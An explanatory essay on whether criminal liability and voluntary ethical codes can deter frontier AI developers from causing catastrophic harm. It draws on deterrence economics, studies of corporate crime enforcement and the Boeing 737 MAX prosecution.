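# Can criminal liability and voluntary ethical codes deter catastrophic harms from AI?

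## What deterrence needs in order to work

Deterrence is the prevention of an act through fear of the penalty for it. Criminologists distinguish general deterrence, in which the threat of punishment keeps people at large from offending, from specific deterrence, in which someone who has been punished refrains from offending again. Governments rely on deterrence against theft and violence, and against companies that pollute or defraud. Whether it can prevent catastrophic harm from artificial intelligence is a newer question. Catastrophic harm means harm on the scale of mass deaths or many billions of dollars, up to human extinction. Frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the most capable AI models, have much of the power to prevent it.

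Lawmakers and companies have two familiar tools for influencing those developers. Criminal liability exposes developers to conviction and punishment by the state. A voluntary code is a set of conduct rules that an organisation or profession adopts without being legally required to. Economists and criminologists have spent decades studying when threats change behaviour, and their findings give some idea of what to expect when the possible harm is enormous, improbable and perhaps irreversible.

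### Criminal and civil liability

Researchers at an AI company might test a new model by prompting it to write a sophisticated computer worm, which then slips through a flaw in the company's containment measures and spreads to millions of machines worldwide. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes this kind of accident.

The owners of those machines could sue. This is civil liability, which usually results in compensation. Under the law of torts, which covers injuries outside contract, everyone owes a general duty to take reasonable care, and a company that breaches this duty is negligent. For a few activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, courts impose strict civil liability, which means the company pays for the harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development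 could conceivably become one of these activities, but note that judges are reluctant to add new ones.

A prosecutor could also bring charges, but these are harder to prove. The prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and most crimes require mens rea, a guilty mind. Depending on the offence, that can mean intention, knowledge, recklessness or sometimes negligence. An engineer who releases the worm to wreck other people's computers acts intentionally. A manager who knows about the flaw but runs the test anyway because the launch date is close is reckless. A manager who never thought to check the containment is at most negligent, which is not enough for many serious crimes. Many of the AI accidents people worry about would resemble this last case. Legislators can create strict criminal liability, which requires no guilty mind, but they mostly reserve it for regulatory offences.

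Deterrence also requires someone to punish. A company can be fined but not imprisoned, and under the US rule of respondeat superior it is liable for what its employees do within the scope of their work and for its benefit. Instead of seeking a conviction, prosecutors often sign a deferred prosecution agreement, under which they file charges and later drop them if the company pays a penalty and reforms. Individuals can go to prison, but prosecutors must prove mens rea (a guilty state of mind) against a particular person, and in a large firm the person who made the decision may not be the one who knew about the danger. For certain regulatory offences, the US responsible corporate officer doctrine allows a court to convict a manager who had the power to prevent the violation, even if the manager neither took part in it nor knew about it. Government officials are even harder to prosecute. No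 international court can convict a state of a crime, so only individual officials can stand trial, usually after they have lost power.

### The expected penalty

The standard model of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker. In Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of an article from 1968, a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the person could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. Write Y for the offender's income including the proceeds of the offence, f for the punishment in money terms, p for the probability of conviction and U for the utility of income. The expected utility of offending is then

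p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

The expected penalty, p × f, deters somebody who is neutral about risk when it is larger than the gain from the act.

Becker includes prison in the same calculation by pricing a sentence at the prisoner's lost earnings plus the value he places on his lost freedom and consumption. A year in prison therefore generally costs a highly paid executive more than it costs a poor burglar.

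If only the product p × f matters, a state can halve the chance of conviction, double the punishment and deter exactly as much crime as before. Police and courts cost money to run, whereas a fine only transfers money. Becker therefore concluded that, for risk-neutral offenders, society would lose least by pushing the probability of conviction close to zero and making the punishment very large. This approach is appealing for catastrophic harm because catastrophes are rare anyway and a legislature can set penalties as high as it likes, but it works only if real people respond to tiny chances of huge penalties and offenders can pay them.

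Nagin's *Deterrence*, a review of research on crime, finds that the certainty of apprehension deters far more than the severity of the punishment. Virginia's Project Exile threatened felons in Richmond with much longer federal sentences for gun crimes, and the study that Nagin relies on found no apparent effect. In Florida, penalties jump when offenders turn 18 and move to the adult courts, yet researchers found no statistically significant drop in offending at that age. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two strikes, who faced 25 years or more for a third, had arrest rates about 20% lower than a comparable group with one strike. But the cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit. In a randomised trial with people who owed court-ordered fines, by contrast, the imminent threat of a short time in jail was a powerful incentive to pay. Nagin infers that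 adding years to an already long sentence deters little and possibly nothing.

The evidence on speed of punishment is thinner. Tyler (2025) ranks it second, behind certainty and ahead of severity. Nagin is more cautious, noting that researchers have found speed hard to measure and that its effect is unclear even in theory, because someone facing prison may prefer to get the sentence over with. He plausibly suggests that certainty has a strong effect because an arrest by itself can bring censure from friends and family and a loss of social and economic standing, regardless of the sentence.

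These studies concern individual offenders, not boards of directors. In principle, a company should be easier to deter, since its managers are supposed to weigh costs against gains. Yeager (2016), in *The Elusive Deterrence of Corporate Crime*, accepts that logic but thinks companies are less sensitive to legal threats than the classic model suggests, a claim that researchers have tested in a separate set of studies. Even if the model is right and the company calculates perfectly, deterrence still faces problems.

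### Punishing results and punishing conduct

In an example with invented numbers, a company can save $2bn by skipping a safeguard. Skipping it adds a 1% chance of an accident that does $500bn of harm, so the expected loss to the world is $5bn and the company ought to pay for the safeguard. If the accident happens, there is a 30% chance of a conviction. The company is worth $100bn, so it can lose no more than that.

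| What the state punishes | Chance that the penalty falls on the firm | Penalty | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accident | 0.3% (1% × 30%) | $100bn | $0.3bn |
| The accident, with conviction certain | 1% | $100bn | $1bn |
| The accident, with a penalty large enough to offset the saving | 0.3% | about $667bn | $2bn |
| The missing safeguard | 20% | $20bn | $4bn |

A company that faces punishment only for the accident skips the safeguard, because the expected penalty is $0.3bn and the safeguard costs $2bn. Better prosecution would not change this, since even certain conviction would raise the expected penalty to only $1bn. A penalty above $667bn would be large enough in theory, but the company could not pay it. A $20bn fine for omitting the safeguard does deter the company, because inspectors detect the omission one time in five, which makes the expected fine $4bn.

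The first three rows describe a result offence, such as manslaughter, which requires that the harm occur. The last row describes a conduct offence, such as drunk driving, which is complete as soon as someone does something forbidden or fails to do something required. The conduct offence deters better here because punishment doesn't depend on the 1% chance of harm. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) makes the same point with smaller figures. Suppose an act gains someone 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. Punishment that comes only after harm fails to deter anyone with assets under 500, but assets of 50 are enough if punishment for the act itself is certain.

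Better detection can also substitute for a larger fine. A legislature might well be reluctant to fine a company $20bn for an omission that has hurt nobody. If inspectors caught 80% of omissions instead of 20%, any fine above $2.5bn would be enough to deter the company. If detection stayed at 20%, a fine of $25bn would make the expected penalty equal to the expected harm, so even a company that could save $4.5bn by omitting the safeguard would install it. All of this assumes that somebody can say in advance which safeguard the company should install, which is a large assumption for a technology as young as frontier AI.

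The $100bn ceiling is an example of what economists call the judgment-proof problem, in which a party cannot pay the damages or fine that the harm would justify. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) observes that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000. It also describes an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility may build the plant when it should not, and may also spend too little on running it safely. Insurance does not automatically help, because a company with few assets has less reason to insure against losses it would never have to bear.

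The ceiling weakens deterrence less under a negligence rule than under strict civil liability. Suppose the company in the example faces a 3% chance of the accident without the safeguard and 2% with it, and that courts always find against a liable company. Under strict liability, the safeguard lowers expected payments from $3bn to $2bn. It saves $1bn but costs $2bn, so the company skips it. Under a negligence rule, a company that installs the safeguard has taken due care and owes nothing. The safeguard then saves the whole $3bn, so the company has reason to install it. This advantage disappears if the company's assets are small enough, or if courts cannot tell what due care was.

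Shavell argues that the state should use fines first and turn to imprisonment, which is expensive, when the offender's wealth has run out. That is an argument for prosecuting executives over catastrophic risks. But imprisonment also has a maximum, a life sentence, and an executive in the example would still face at most a 0.3% chance of one. Nagin's review suggests that a long sentence at those odds would do little to deter them.

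### Liability or prior regulation

The law still deals with most wrongs through punishment or compensation after the event, and there are good reasons for that. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) identifies four considerations that should determine whether society controls a risk through liability for harm or through safety rules set in advance.

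The first is knowledge. If companies understand a risk better than the state does, they should generally choose their own precautions and pay for the harm they cause. But the threat of a later lawsuit will not protect anyone if a regulator knows that an insecticide causes cancer and its users do not. For frontier AI, this factor mostly favors liability, because van der Merwe and colleagues expect significant gaps in information and technical competence between regulators and the companies.

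As explained above, ability to pay points the other way, and so does the chance that the injurer will never be sued. Someone whose bank login is stolen may never learn that an AI system was involved, let alone which one. People would almost certainly notice a catastrophe, but victims would still have to trace it through users, modifiers and developers. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they find "enormous" damages unfair.

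Finally, liability costs little to administer because nobody has to examine a company's conduct until harm occurs. Shavell (2012) demonstrates this advantage for the negligence rule in particular. It matters less in frontier AI, where there are only a few companies to inspect and a single failure could cost more than any inspectorate.

On balance, these considerations favour prior rules for catastrophic AI risk, though the regulator's ignorance is the serious objection. Rules and liability can also be combined. In the model in Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), where the regulator knows too little and the injurer may escape suit or be unable to pay, using both generally does better than using either alone. Van der Merwe and colleagues take a similar position on AI. They want tort law in a supporting role and would choose regulation if they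 could have only one.

Criminal law can serve either approach. Tort suits generally wait for an injury, but a prosecutor can charge an attempt or a breach of a safety rule even if nobody has been hurt. This is probably the best reason to use criminal law, and an offence that applies only after a catastrophe lacks that advantage.

### When no court is left

If the accident in this example killed everyone, nobody would be left to prosecute or try the case. The probability of punishment after the harm would be zero, and so would the expected penalty, however severe the statute. A catastrophe that destroys a government, or leaves the people who caused it in charge of one, has nearly the same effect.

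People who believe that an AI system is likely to kill them and everyone else have an excellent reason not to build it, even if no law forbids it. But they may accept a small risk to their own lives in return for great wealth or power, which imposes the same risk on billions of people who get no say and much less of the reward. Many others do not believe in the danger, so fear for their own lives does not deter them.

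Disbelief weakens ordinary penalties too, because actors respond to the probability they perceive rather than the true one. If the company's managers sincerely believe the added risk of the accident is 0.01% instead of 1%, their expected penalty falls from $300 million to $3 million, and only a penalty above $66 trillion would deter them. This problem is not rare, because the people most likely to go ahead with a risky project are often those who think it safest. A government that expects its AI programme to bring decisive military superiority can also discount punishment, because it expects nobody to be able to put its officials on trial.

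Conduct offences avoid most of these problems. An executive who is certain that a model is harmless can still expect an inspector to find that a safety test is missing, and the fine is imposed while there are still courts to collect it. Conduct offences do not deter an actor who expects to escape every court or who thinks the gain is worth any fine. For such cases, Shavell would turn from sanctions to physically preventing the act, such as by fencing off a reservoir when polluters are hard to catch or locking the doors of a power plant that is too dangerous to run.

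### How codes are meant to work

A voluntary code has no fine attached, so it can only change behaviour in some other way. Besides the probability and size of punishment, Becker's model includes a person's willingness to commit an illegal act, and he allows that education, for instance, could make people more law-abiding. Supporters of codes hope for a similar effect. An engineer who has come to regard an untested release as shameful feels ashamed of it at once, whether or not anyone finds out. Conscience of this kind can work without an inspector or a surviving court. It can also restrain someone who is wrongly confident, provided that the norm concerns conduct ("always run the test") and not merely results ("never cause a disaster").

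Conscience is hard to rely on because codes for AI mostly bind companies rather than people. Yeager notes that individual conscience often plays a muted role in complex organisations. An engineer, for example, may feel strongly about a test but have no authority over the release date.

Reputation is the second route to deterrence. Customers, investors and prospective employees can turn away from a company that breaks its word, and the loss may exceed any likely fine. This requires that they learn of the breach and care about it. Customers care whether a product works for them, but they may care less about a small chance that it will harm strangers. As with a fine, the penalty is also limited, because a company cannot lose more business than it has.

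Codes also rely on peer pressure. Companies that sign the same code can criticise or expel a member that cheats, and they have a motive to do so if one firm's accident would discredit them all. But companies also look to their competitors' conduct to justify relaxing their own standards. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that irresponsible practices at one frontier developer could spread, since careful companies lose ground to careless ones.

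A voluntary code can acquire some legal force without legislation. In negligence cases, US courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards and best practices as strong evidence that the defendant did not take reasonable care. Once most developers adopt a precaution, skipping it can therefore expose a developer to liability. But that liability arises only after someone has been hurt, and the company can pay damages only up to what it has. The legal risk also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

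## What studies of punished companies have found

Yeager doubts that companies respond to legal threats as the classic model predicts. This is hard to test because nobody knows how much crime companies commit. US agencies count robberies and burglaries every year, but Lund and Sarin (2021) point out in *Corporate Crime and Punishment* that the government makes no attempt to measure corporate crime. Researchers mostly see the offences that authorities have caught, and the number caught depends on how hard the authorities look.

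Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator doubles its inspections and companies respond by cutting their offences from 100 a year to 80. If inspectors now catch 30% of offences instead of 15%, recorded offences rise from 15 to 24, and someone who saw only the records would conclude that inspections had led companies to offend more.

Much corporate misconduct seems to stay hidden. Eugene Soltes, a Harvard business professor whose work Coffee (2022) cites in *Crime and the Corporation*, studied the internal records of several multinational companies and estimated that each recorded at least two instances of misconduct a week. Lund and Sarin used three indirect measures of corporate crime: banks' reports of suspicious transactions involving their own insiders, consumers' complaints about financial products, and whistleblowers' tips to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which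 regulates US financial markets. All three rose during the 2010s, while federal prosecutions of companies, which fell by 29% between 2004 and 2014, continued to decline. This pattern is consistent with weaker enforcement encouraging crime, but Lund and Sarin acknowledge that banks may also have become more careful about reporting and that whistleblowers may have learned that the SEC pays large rewards.

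### Two reviews of the evidence

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014), a Campbell systematic review by Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, is the broadest attempt to pool the research and covers 106 published and unpublished studies. Laws had a small deterrent effect on companies. Regulatory measures had a modest but consistent effect on individuals and mixed effects on companies. Combining several measures had a small but consistent effect on both. The evidence on the other measures, including punishment, was too mixed to support a conclusion. Simpson and colleagues rated the overall quality of the evidence as low and noticed that older studies were more likely to find an effect, perhaps because their designs were weaker.

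Four of the six reviewers then carried out a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies statistically. Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016), in *What Works?*, took 80 effect sizes from 58 studies. An effect size puts the change in offending on a common scale, so that researchers can average a study of pollution fines with a study of safety inspections. They sorted the interventions, or "treatments", into four types:

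- law, meaning new statutes and changes to old ones;
- punitive sanctions, such as arrests, fines and the likelihood of prosecution;
- regulatory policy, such as inspections;
- multiple treatments, meaning more than one of these at once.

Regulatory policy was the only single treatment that significantly reduced offending by companies, and this result did not hold across all types of study and effect size. Combinations of treatments consistently reduced offending by both companies and individuals.

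Inspections probably did better than fines because the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment, as Nagin found for ordinary crime, though a meta-analysis cannot establish this for certain. A company that expects an inspector every year has reason to think somebody will notice a violation, whereas a higher maximum fine does not change the chance of discovery. The criminologist John Braithwaite interprets the results this way in *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016), a comment on the meta-analysis. Schell-Busey and colleagues also favour inspections with a cooperative or educational element, which could help companies that break rules they have not understood.

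Combinations of tools may work because corporate crime is so varied. A threat that worries a board of directors may mean little to a plant manager. But studies of combinations rarely show which tool mattered, and an agency that uses several at once may have more money and determination than others, which could explain its results.

The two reviews come from largely the same team, but their results differ. The first found a small effect of laws on companies and mixed results for regulation, while the second found a significant effect only for regulation. The results evidently depend on which studies the reviewers include and how they sort them. The result for combinations is better supported, since it appears in both reviews.

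Some of the reviewers later questioned whether meta-analysis suited this research. It assumes that the studies measure the same thing, but corporate crime can include price-fixing, chemical spills and false accounts. Rorie, Alper and colleagues (2018) used their own data to show the problem in *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity*. Studies may disagree because they examined different phenomena, in which case the average describes none of them.

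Braithwaite finds the conclusions of the meta-analysis credible within the limits of the data, but he doubts that a tighter definition of crime is the remedy. Governments pass workplace safety laws to prevent deaths and injuries, so he would rather count those. He would judge action against mortgage fraud by whether it stops the fraud from growing into a global financial crisis. This is the right standard for catastrophic harm, though it is hard to apply before the harm occurs. He is not a neutral judge of the results, since they support responsive regulation, a strategy he has long advocated in which regulators begin with persuasion and escalate to punishment.

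### Convicting executives

Many people who think corporate fines are too weak would prosecute managers instead. The US Justice Department says it wants to do this, and uses the threat of corporate liability to get evidence against employees. Buell (2024), in *The Limits of Individual Prosecutions in Deterring Corporate Fraud*, examined the court records of more than 100 prosecutions since the 2008 financial crisis.

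Federal prosecutors ordinarily convict nearly everyone they charge, but Buell found only 13 prison sentences in 60 cases over mortgage-backed securities, the Libor interest-rate benchmark and currency trading. He counts one prison sentence from over a dozen prosecutions after scandals at BP, General Motors, Volkswagen and Boeing. The law allows very long sentences for such offences. Prosecutors failed mostly because they could not win convictions or defend them on appeal.

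Buell argues that these cases are hard to win partly because the defendants worked for lawful businesses. A court has to separate fraud from aggressive but legal trading, which leaves more room for doubt than a robbery does. Prosecutors usually have to start with junior employees, whose messages and actions can prove both the forbidden conduct and the guilty mind. Jurors and judges then wonder whether the defendant was just doing a job or is taking the blame for superiors. The difficulty grows with the size of the company and the number of countries it operates in. If he is right, bigger budgets and more zeal would help prosecutors less than their critics suppose. But his cases are the most prominent and fiercely contested ones, so their failure rate probably overstates the difficulty of an average case.

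A working paper by Justin Hopkins, Dain Donelson and Andrea Tillet covers more ordinary cases. They analysed over 7,000 allegations of white-collar crime, including many that prosecutors declined to pursue. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Hopkins teaches, executives were 23% less likely to face prosecution than non-executives in similar cases. Cases against executives were twice as likely to go to trial and lasted 341 days longer, so prosecutors filed them only when the evidence was very strong. Executives who did face charges were 12% more likely than other defendants to receive a jail sentence, and their sentences were nearly eight months longer.

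The two differences largely cancel out, and the researchers conclude that executives have no special immunity. In Becker's model, risk-neutral offenders respond only to the probability of punishment multiplied by its severity, so executives would be deterred about as much as others. But if certainty deters more than severity, a smaller chance of a longer sentence deters executives less than the model predicts.

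The comparison also leaves out executives whose conduct never came to an agency's attention. Coffee describes how senior managers can avoid that attention. In the example, a junior manager bribes foreign officials to win contracts, and senior managers have some idea of it but never authorised it. Prosecutors probably could not convict them of helping or conspiring, so they are safest staying ignorant. They can even reward juniors for results that are hard to achieve legally, without asking how the juniors achieved them.

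### Fines and share prices

Coffee observes that share prices almost never fall when authorities announce a corporate penalty, even a record one. Facebook's shares rose 1.8% on the day in 2019 that the Federal Trade Commission imposed a $5 billion civil penalty on the company. Coffee also cites the law professor Brandon Garrett, who calculated that fines on public companies between 2001 and 2012 averaged 0.04% of their market value, or $40 million for a company worth $100 billion.

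Share price changes at the announcement are weaker evidence than they seem, because investors often sell much earlier, when news of a likely prosecution first appears, and may by then have feared a worse outcome. Coffee accepts this and thinks the loss of reputation often exceeds the fine. But part of the early fall may have occurred because investors learned that the business was less profitable than its accounts showed, not because its reputation suffered. In either case, fear of scandal gives a company a reason to obey the law only if it expects someone to find out about a violation.

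Lund and Sarin provide another sign that fines are too small. Public companies that prosecutors charged more than once between 2001 and 2018 were much larger than those charged once. The companies charged more than once paid fines about twice as big on average, but smaller in proportion to their revenue and market value. Lund and Sarin suspect that large companies reoffend because the fines barely hurt them. But a large company has more employees who might commit a crime, so it would face more prosecutions even if its staff were just as honest.

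Courts hesitate to impose much larger fines because employees and creditors may suffer. Coffee therefore proposes an "equity fine", which a company would pay in its own shares. This would dilute the shareholders' stake without using the cash that pays wages. Severe penalties would be easier to impose, but the limit Shavell identified would remain, because a company's shares are worth no more than the company.

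### How pay can undo a penalty

A fine on a company deters only if it changes what managers do, and the company decides how to pay them. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*, model how shareholders respond to fines. In the model, a manager divides effort between two profitable activities, one useful and one harmful. The manager dislikes effort, so the shareholders offer a share of the profits, choosing the share that leaves them the most money.

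In the paper's numerical example, the manager has one unit of effort to spend. Without a fine, the shareholders offer the manager 0.4% of profits, and the manager puts 0.64 of the unit into the useful activity and 0.36 into the harmful one. Total profits are 5. The harmful activity brings in 1.8 of that and causes outsiders losses of 9.

The state then introduces a fine that takes about 13% of the profit from the harmful activity. If pay stays the same, the manager does less harm, and the damage falls to 7.65 (the paper's equations give 7.8). The manager works less instead of moving the spare effort to the useful activity, because a 0.4% share no longer makes full effort worthwhile. The shareholders respond by raising the share to 0.42%. This restores full effort, now split between 0.70 useful and 0.30 harmful, and the damage rises to 8.17. The new contract has cancelled about a third of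 the fine's benefit, even though nobody told the manager to break the law.

The fine still does some good, and a fine that took all the profit from the harmful activity would end it. Admati and colleagues describe weak enforcement, and their argument is theoretical. They don't measure how often boards adjust pay in this way.

Their model also implies that a conduct offence with a strict standard and a small fine can lead to more harmful activity than one with a looser standard and the same fine. Suppose the company pays a fixed fine of 0.25 if its harmful activity exceeds a legal limit. With a limit of 0.20, the company obeys, because obeying costs less than the fine. With a limit of 0.05, obeying costs more than the fine, so the company pays the fine and returns to an activity level of 0.36.

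A fine on the manager personally is much more expensive for shareholders to undo. In the example, a fine of 0.04, twice the manager's pay, would force them to raise the manager's profit share from 0.4% to almost 9.3% to restore the old incentives. It is cheaper for them to promise to pay the fine themselves, and executives' contracts routinely include such promises or insurance. Delaware, where most large US companies are registered, excludes deliberate crimes from this protection, but only after a final judgment that can no longer be appealed, and few cases get that far.

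Because a company cannot serve a prison sentence for its chief executive, Admati and colleagues conclude that criminal liability for leaders may be the most powerful deterrent to serious misconduct. They concede that convictions are rare, and Buell's results suggest that this will be hard to change. A company can also weaken the deterrent by funding an expensive defence or paying more to managers who accept the risk of prison. In the model, extra pay can also overcome a manager's moral qualms, and a company interested only in profit would avoid hiring someone who had them.

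### Leniency and guilty pleas

Prosecutors increasingly offer lighter treatment to companies that help them. In May 2025 the Justice Department announced that it would not charge companies that voluntarily report their misconduct, cooperate fully and put things right. Admati and colleagues show how this leniency could increase harm. In one of their examples, a company adopts a compliance programme that raises the chance of detection from 40% to 60% in each period, and earns a 40% discount on its fine. Its misconduct ends sooner, but the discount makes misconduct more profitable, so the company commits nearly three times as much of it until then. Expected harm rises from 7.1 to 8.7. If the state required the same programme and gave no discount, expected harm would fall to 5.1.

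With lower fines, the discount sometimes reduces harm, so the model doesn't support a general conclusion about leniency. But when an opportunity for misconduct arises only once, a discount never reduces the harm and may increase it, because there is no continuing misconduct for early detection to stop. A catastrophic accident resembles this case more than a long-running fraud does. Leniency makes more sense for a company that reports a missing safeguard before an accident, because the report could still prevent it.

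The deferred prosecution agreement is the best-known form of leniency. Critics call these agreements, including Boeing's, a slap on the wrist, while the Justice Department says they transform companies. Shirley (2023) tested the department's claim in a working paper, *Crime and Punishment*. She gathered 127 deferred or non-prosecution agreements and 85 guilty pleas by US public companies between 2001 and 2018. She compared each company's conduct before and after its first settlement, using the different settlement dates to separate the effect of settling from general trends.

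| Change after settlement, in percentage points | After an agreement | After a guilty plea | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimes that led to federal prosecution | −14 | +2 (not significant) | 0.04 |
| The same, financial crimes only | −18 | −21 (not significant) | 0.89 |
| Regulatory violations | +7 (weakly significant) | 0 | 0.117 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two kinds of settlement had the same effect. In the full sample, companies that signed agreements were less likely than companies that pleaded guilty to commit another crime that led to charges. This difference disappears among companies whose original offence was financial, although only 18 of those had pleaded guilty. Shirley also reports in the abstract that companies with agreements were more likely than convicted companies to break regulations later, but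 that difference is not statistically significant.

Even the first result may not be an effect of the agreements. Prosecutors choose which companies to offer them to. In foreign bribery, 38 of 43 cases ended in agreements, while 30 of 34 environmental cases ended in guilty pleas. Companies that had already begun to reform may also have found it easier to get an agreement. Shirley describes her findings as associations for this reason.

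Shirley found no clear additional benefit when an agreement included a compliance programme, a compliance officer or an independent monitor, so these reforms may not explain any benefit that agreements have. Gallo and colleagues, whose study Shirley cites, found that companies committed fewer regulatory violations while a monitor was in place and more after the monitor left. That looks more like the effect of inspection than of a change in corporate culture.

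All of this evidence concerns specific deterrence. An agreement could reform the company that signed it and still weaken general deterrence by showing other companies that they can avoid a conviction. Shirley's comparison cannot detect that effect.

### The case for punishment

None of these studies shows that punishment fails. Dyck, Morse and Zingales, whom Admati and colleagues cite, estimate that only a third of frauds at large public companies are ever detected. When a study relies on detected offences, a real deterrent effect can easily go unnoticed, and better detection can look like more crime. Authorities also tend to punish the worst offenders, who may still behave worse than other companies even if punishment has improved their conduct.

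Researchers have also mostly observed weak enforcement. Companies lose 0.04% of their value and executives seldom go to prison, so disappointing results are weak evidence of what large and likely penalties would achieve. Shirley cites a study by Nguyen that comes closer to testing their effect. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the Federal Bureau of Investigation shifted its priorities to counterterrorism, and white-collar crime rose significantly. The Bureau made this change for reasons unrelated to corporate fraud, so reverse causation is unlikely. This is good evidence that companies and their employees notice when enforcement weakens.

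Punishment probably also makes inspections more effective, since a company has less reason to fear an inspector whose report has no consequences. The success of multiple treatments fits this idea but does not prove it. Buell objects that reformers keep demanding more indictments when the difficulty is getting convictions. He would still have prosecutors charge individuals, but he would put more effort into regulation that prevents the crime. Few of these writers doubt that likely punishment would deter corporate crime, so they disagree mainly about whether a government can make punishment likely.

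### From fraud to catastrophe

Fraud and pollution are usually profitable, and companies can repeat them for years, so managers can learn from experience how often authorities catch offenders and how large the penalties are. They have no such experience with catastrophic accidents. A manager who releases an unsafe AI model also gains only from skipping the precaution, not from the disaster. The reviews are therefore weak evidence on whether a penalty for causing a catastrophe would deter anyone. They are more directly relevant to breaches of safety rules, such as a missing test or an unreported incident, which may happen often enough for inspectors to find. Even then, inspecting AI companies would bring the same benefits only if the inspectors knew what to look for.

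Convicting individuals would probably be just as hard after an AI accident. BP's oil spill and the crashes of Boeing's aircraft were impossible to hide, and everyone knew which company to investigate, but prosecutors still struggled to show that a particular person was guilty. Investigators of an AI accident would face the same division of knowledge inside a large organisation, and jurors may find the technology harder to understand than an oil well.

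Pay incentives are likely to matter wherever leaders own shares that gain value from a fast launch. The model fits hired managers with small stakes better than founders, who would bear more of a corporate fine because they own more of the company. But founders would also receive more of the profit from taking a risk, and they too can lose no more than their stake.

The evidence on repeat offenders is the least useful for catastrophic harms from AI, because it concerns companies that survived their punishment and had the chance to behave better. When a penalty for fraud proves too small, a state can raise it before the next case, but after mass deaths that correction would come too late for the victims, and there might be no company left to reform.

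## Two prosecuted disasters: Boeing's 737 MAX and the Upper Big Branch mine

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in 2010. US prosecutors brought criminal cases after both disasters, but they charged nobody with causing a death. They accused Boeing of deceiving its regulator. They accused Don Blankenship, chief executive of the company that owned the mine, of conspiring to break safety rules and of misleading investors. Boeing avoided a conviction, and Blankenship served a one-year sentence.

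### What Boeing concealed

Airlines began flying the 737 MAX in 2017. According to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families* (2026), Boeing promoted it as an update to an existing family of planes and as needing little extra pilot training. But the plane had a new automated flight-control system, MCAS. Fortune (2024) reports that on the two flights that crashed, a faulty sensor reading led MCAS to push the nose down, and the pilots could not regain control.

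The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, evaluated the plane before airlines flew it. Prosecutors alleged that two Boeing employees intentionally misled the FAA about changes to MCAS. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, attributed the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with those changes (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026).

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States. This is a conduct offence, so prosecutors could have charged it even if no plane had crashed, but they began to investigate only after the crashes. A law against lying to a regulator can prevent a disaster only if companies expect someone to discover the lie beforehand.

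### From charge to dismissal

Prosecutors filed the charge and a deferred prosecution agreement on the same day. Boeing admitted responsibility and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, and the Justice Department agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company kept its promises. The agreement did not require an independent monitor. According to the trade publisher PubKGroup, the department thought that specific individuals had concealed the information and that the misconduct was not pervasive.

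Prosecutors had spared Boeing a monitor because they blamed individuals, but in 2022 a jury acquitted the only employee who stood trial, a technical pilot who had helped test the plane. His main defence was that he was a scapegoat for failures throughout Boeing's corporate culture.

On January 5, 2024, two days before the agreement's term expired, an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX lost the panel sealing an unused exit during a flight. Paul Cassell, a lawyer for some of the victims' families, argues in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the accident exposed Boeing's failure to keep its safety promises. That May, the Department of Justice made a narrower finding, recorded in its case chronology *United States v. The Boeing Company*, that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to design, implement and enforce a programme to prevent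 and detect fraud.

Boeing then agreed to plead guilty. Under the terms reported in JURIST's *Boeing will plead guilty to fraud conspiracy in US criminal case* (2024), it would have paid a second fine, spent at least $455 million on compliance and safety, and accepted an independent monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea in December 2024, partly because Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of monitor.

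After Donald Trump returned to the presidency, the department stopped demanding a guilty plea and agreed to a more lenient deal. In May 2025 it signed a non-prosecution agreement, promising to seek dismissal of the charge in return for payments and reforms. Boeing no longer had to accept a monitor and could choose its own compliance consultant.

O'Connor granted the dismissal in November 2025, although he thought the agreement failed to ensure the safety of the flying public. In the Northern District of Texas' *United States of America v. The Boeing Company* (2025), he called the government's fear of losing at trial "unserious", because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession covering every element of the crime. But the appeals court's precedents don't allow a judge to make prosecutors continue a case merely because he disagrees with them about the public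 interest.

Some families appealed, while Boeing's lawyer told the court that more than 60 others supported the deal. The Fifth Circuit rejected the appeal in March 2026. In 2023 it had called a challenge to the 2021 agreement premature, and now it held that the challenge was moot because Boeing's breach had ended that agreement. The court refused a rehearing in May, and its final order took effect on June 18, 2026. The judges noted that prosecutors could still revive the charge if Boeing broke the 2025 agreement, so the company faces some threat of punishment.

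### What Boeing paid

NewsNation's *Boeing agrees to $2.5B settlement to resolve US criminal probe* and Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) describe the two agreements that took effect.

| Purpose | 2021 agreement | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | $243.6m | $243.6m |
| Compensation for airlines | $1,770m | none |
| Fund for victims' families | $500m | $444.5m |
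| Compliance, safety and quality programmes | no fixed sum | $455m |
| Total | about $2.51bn | about $1.14bn |

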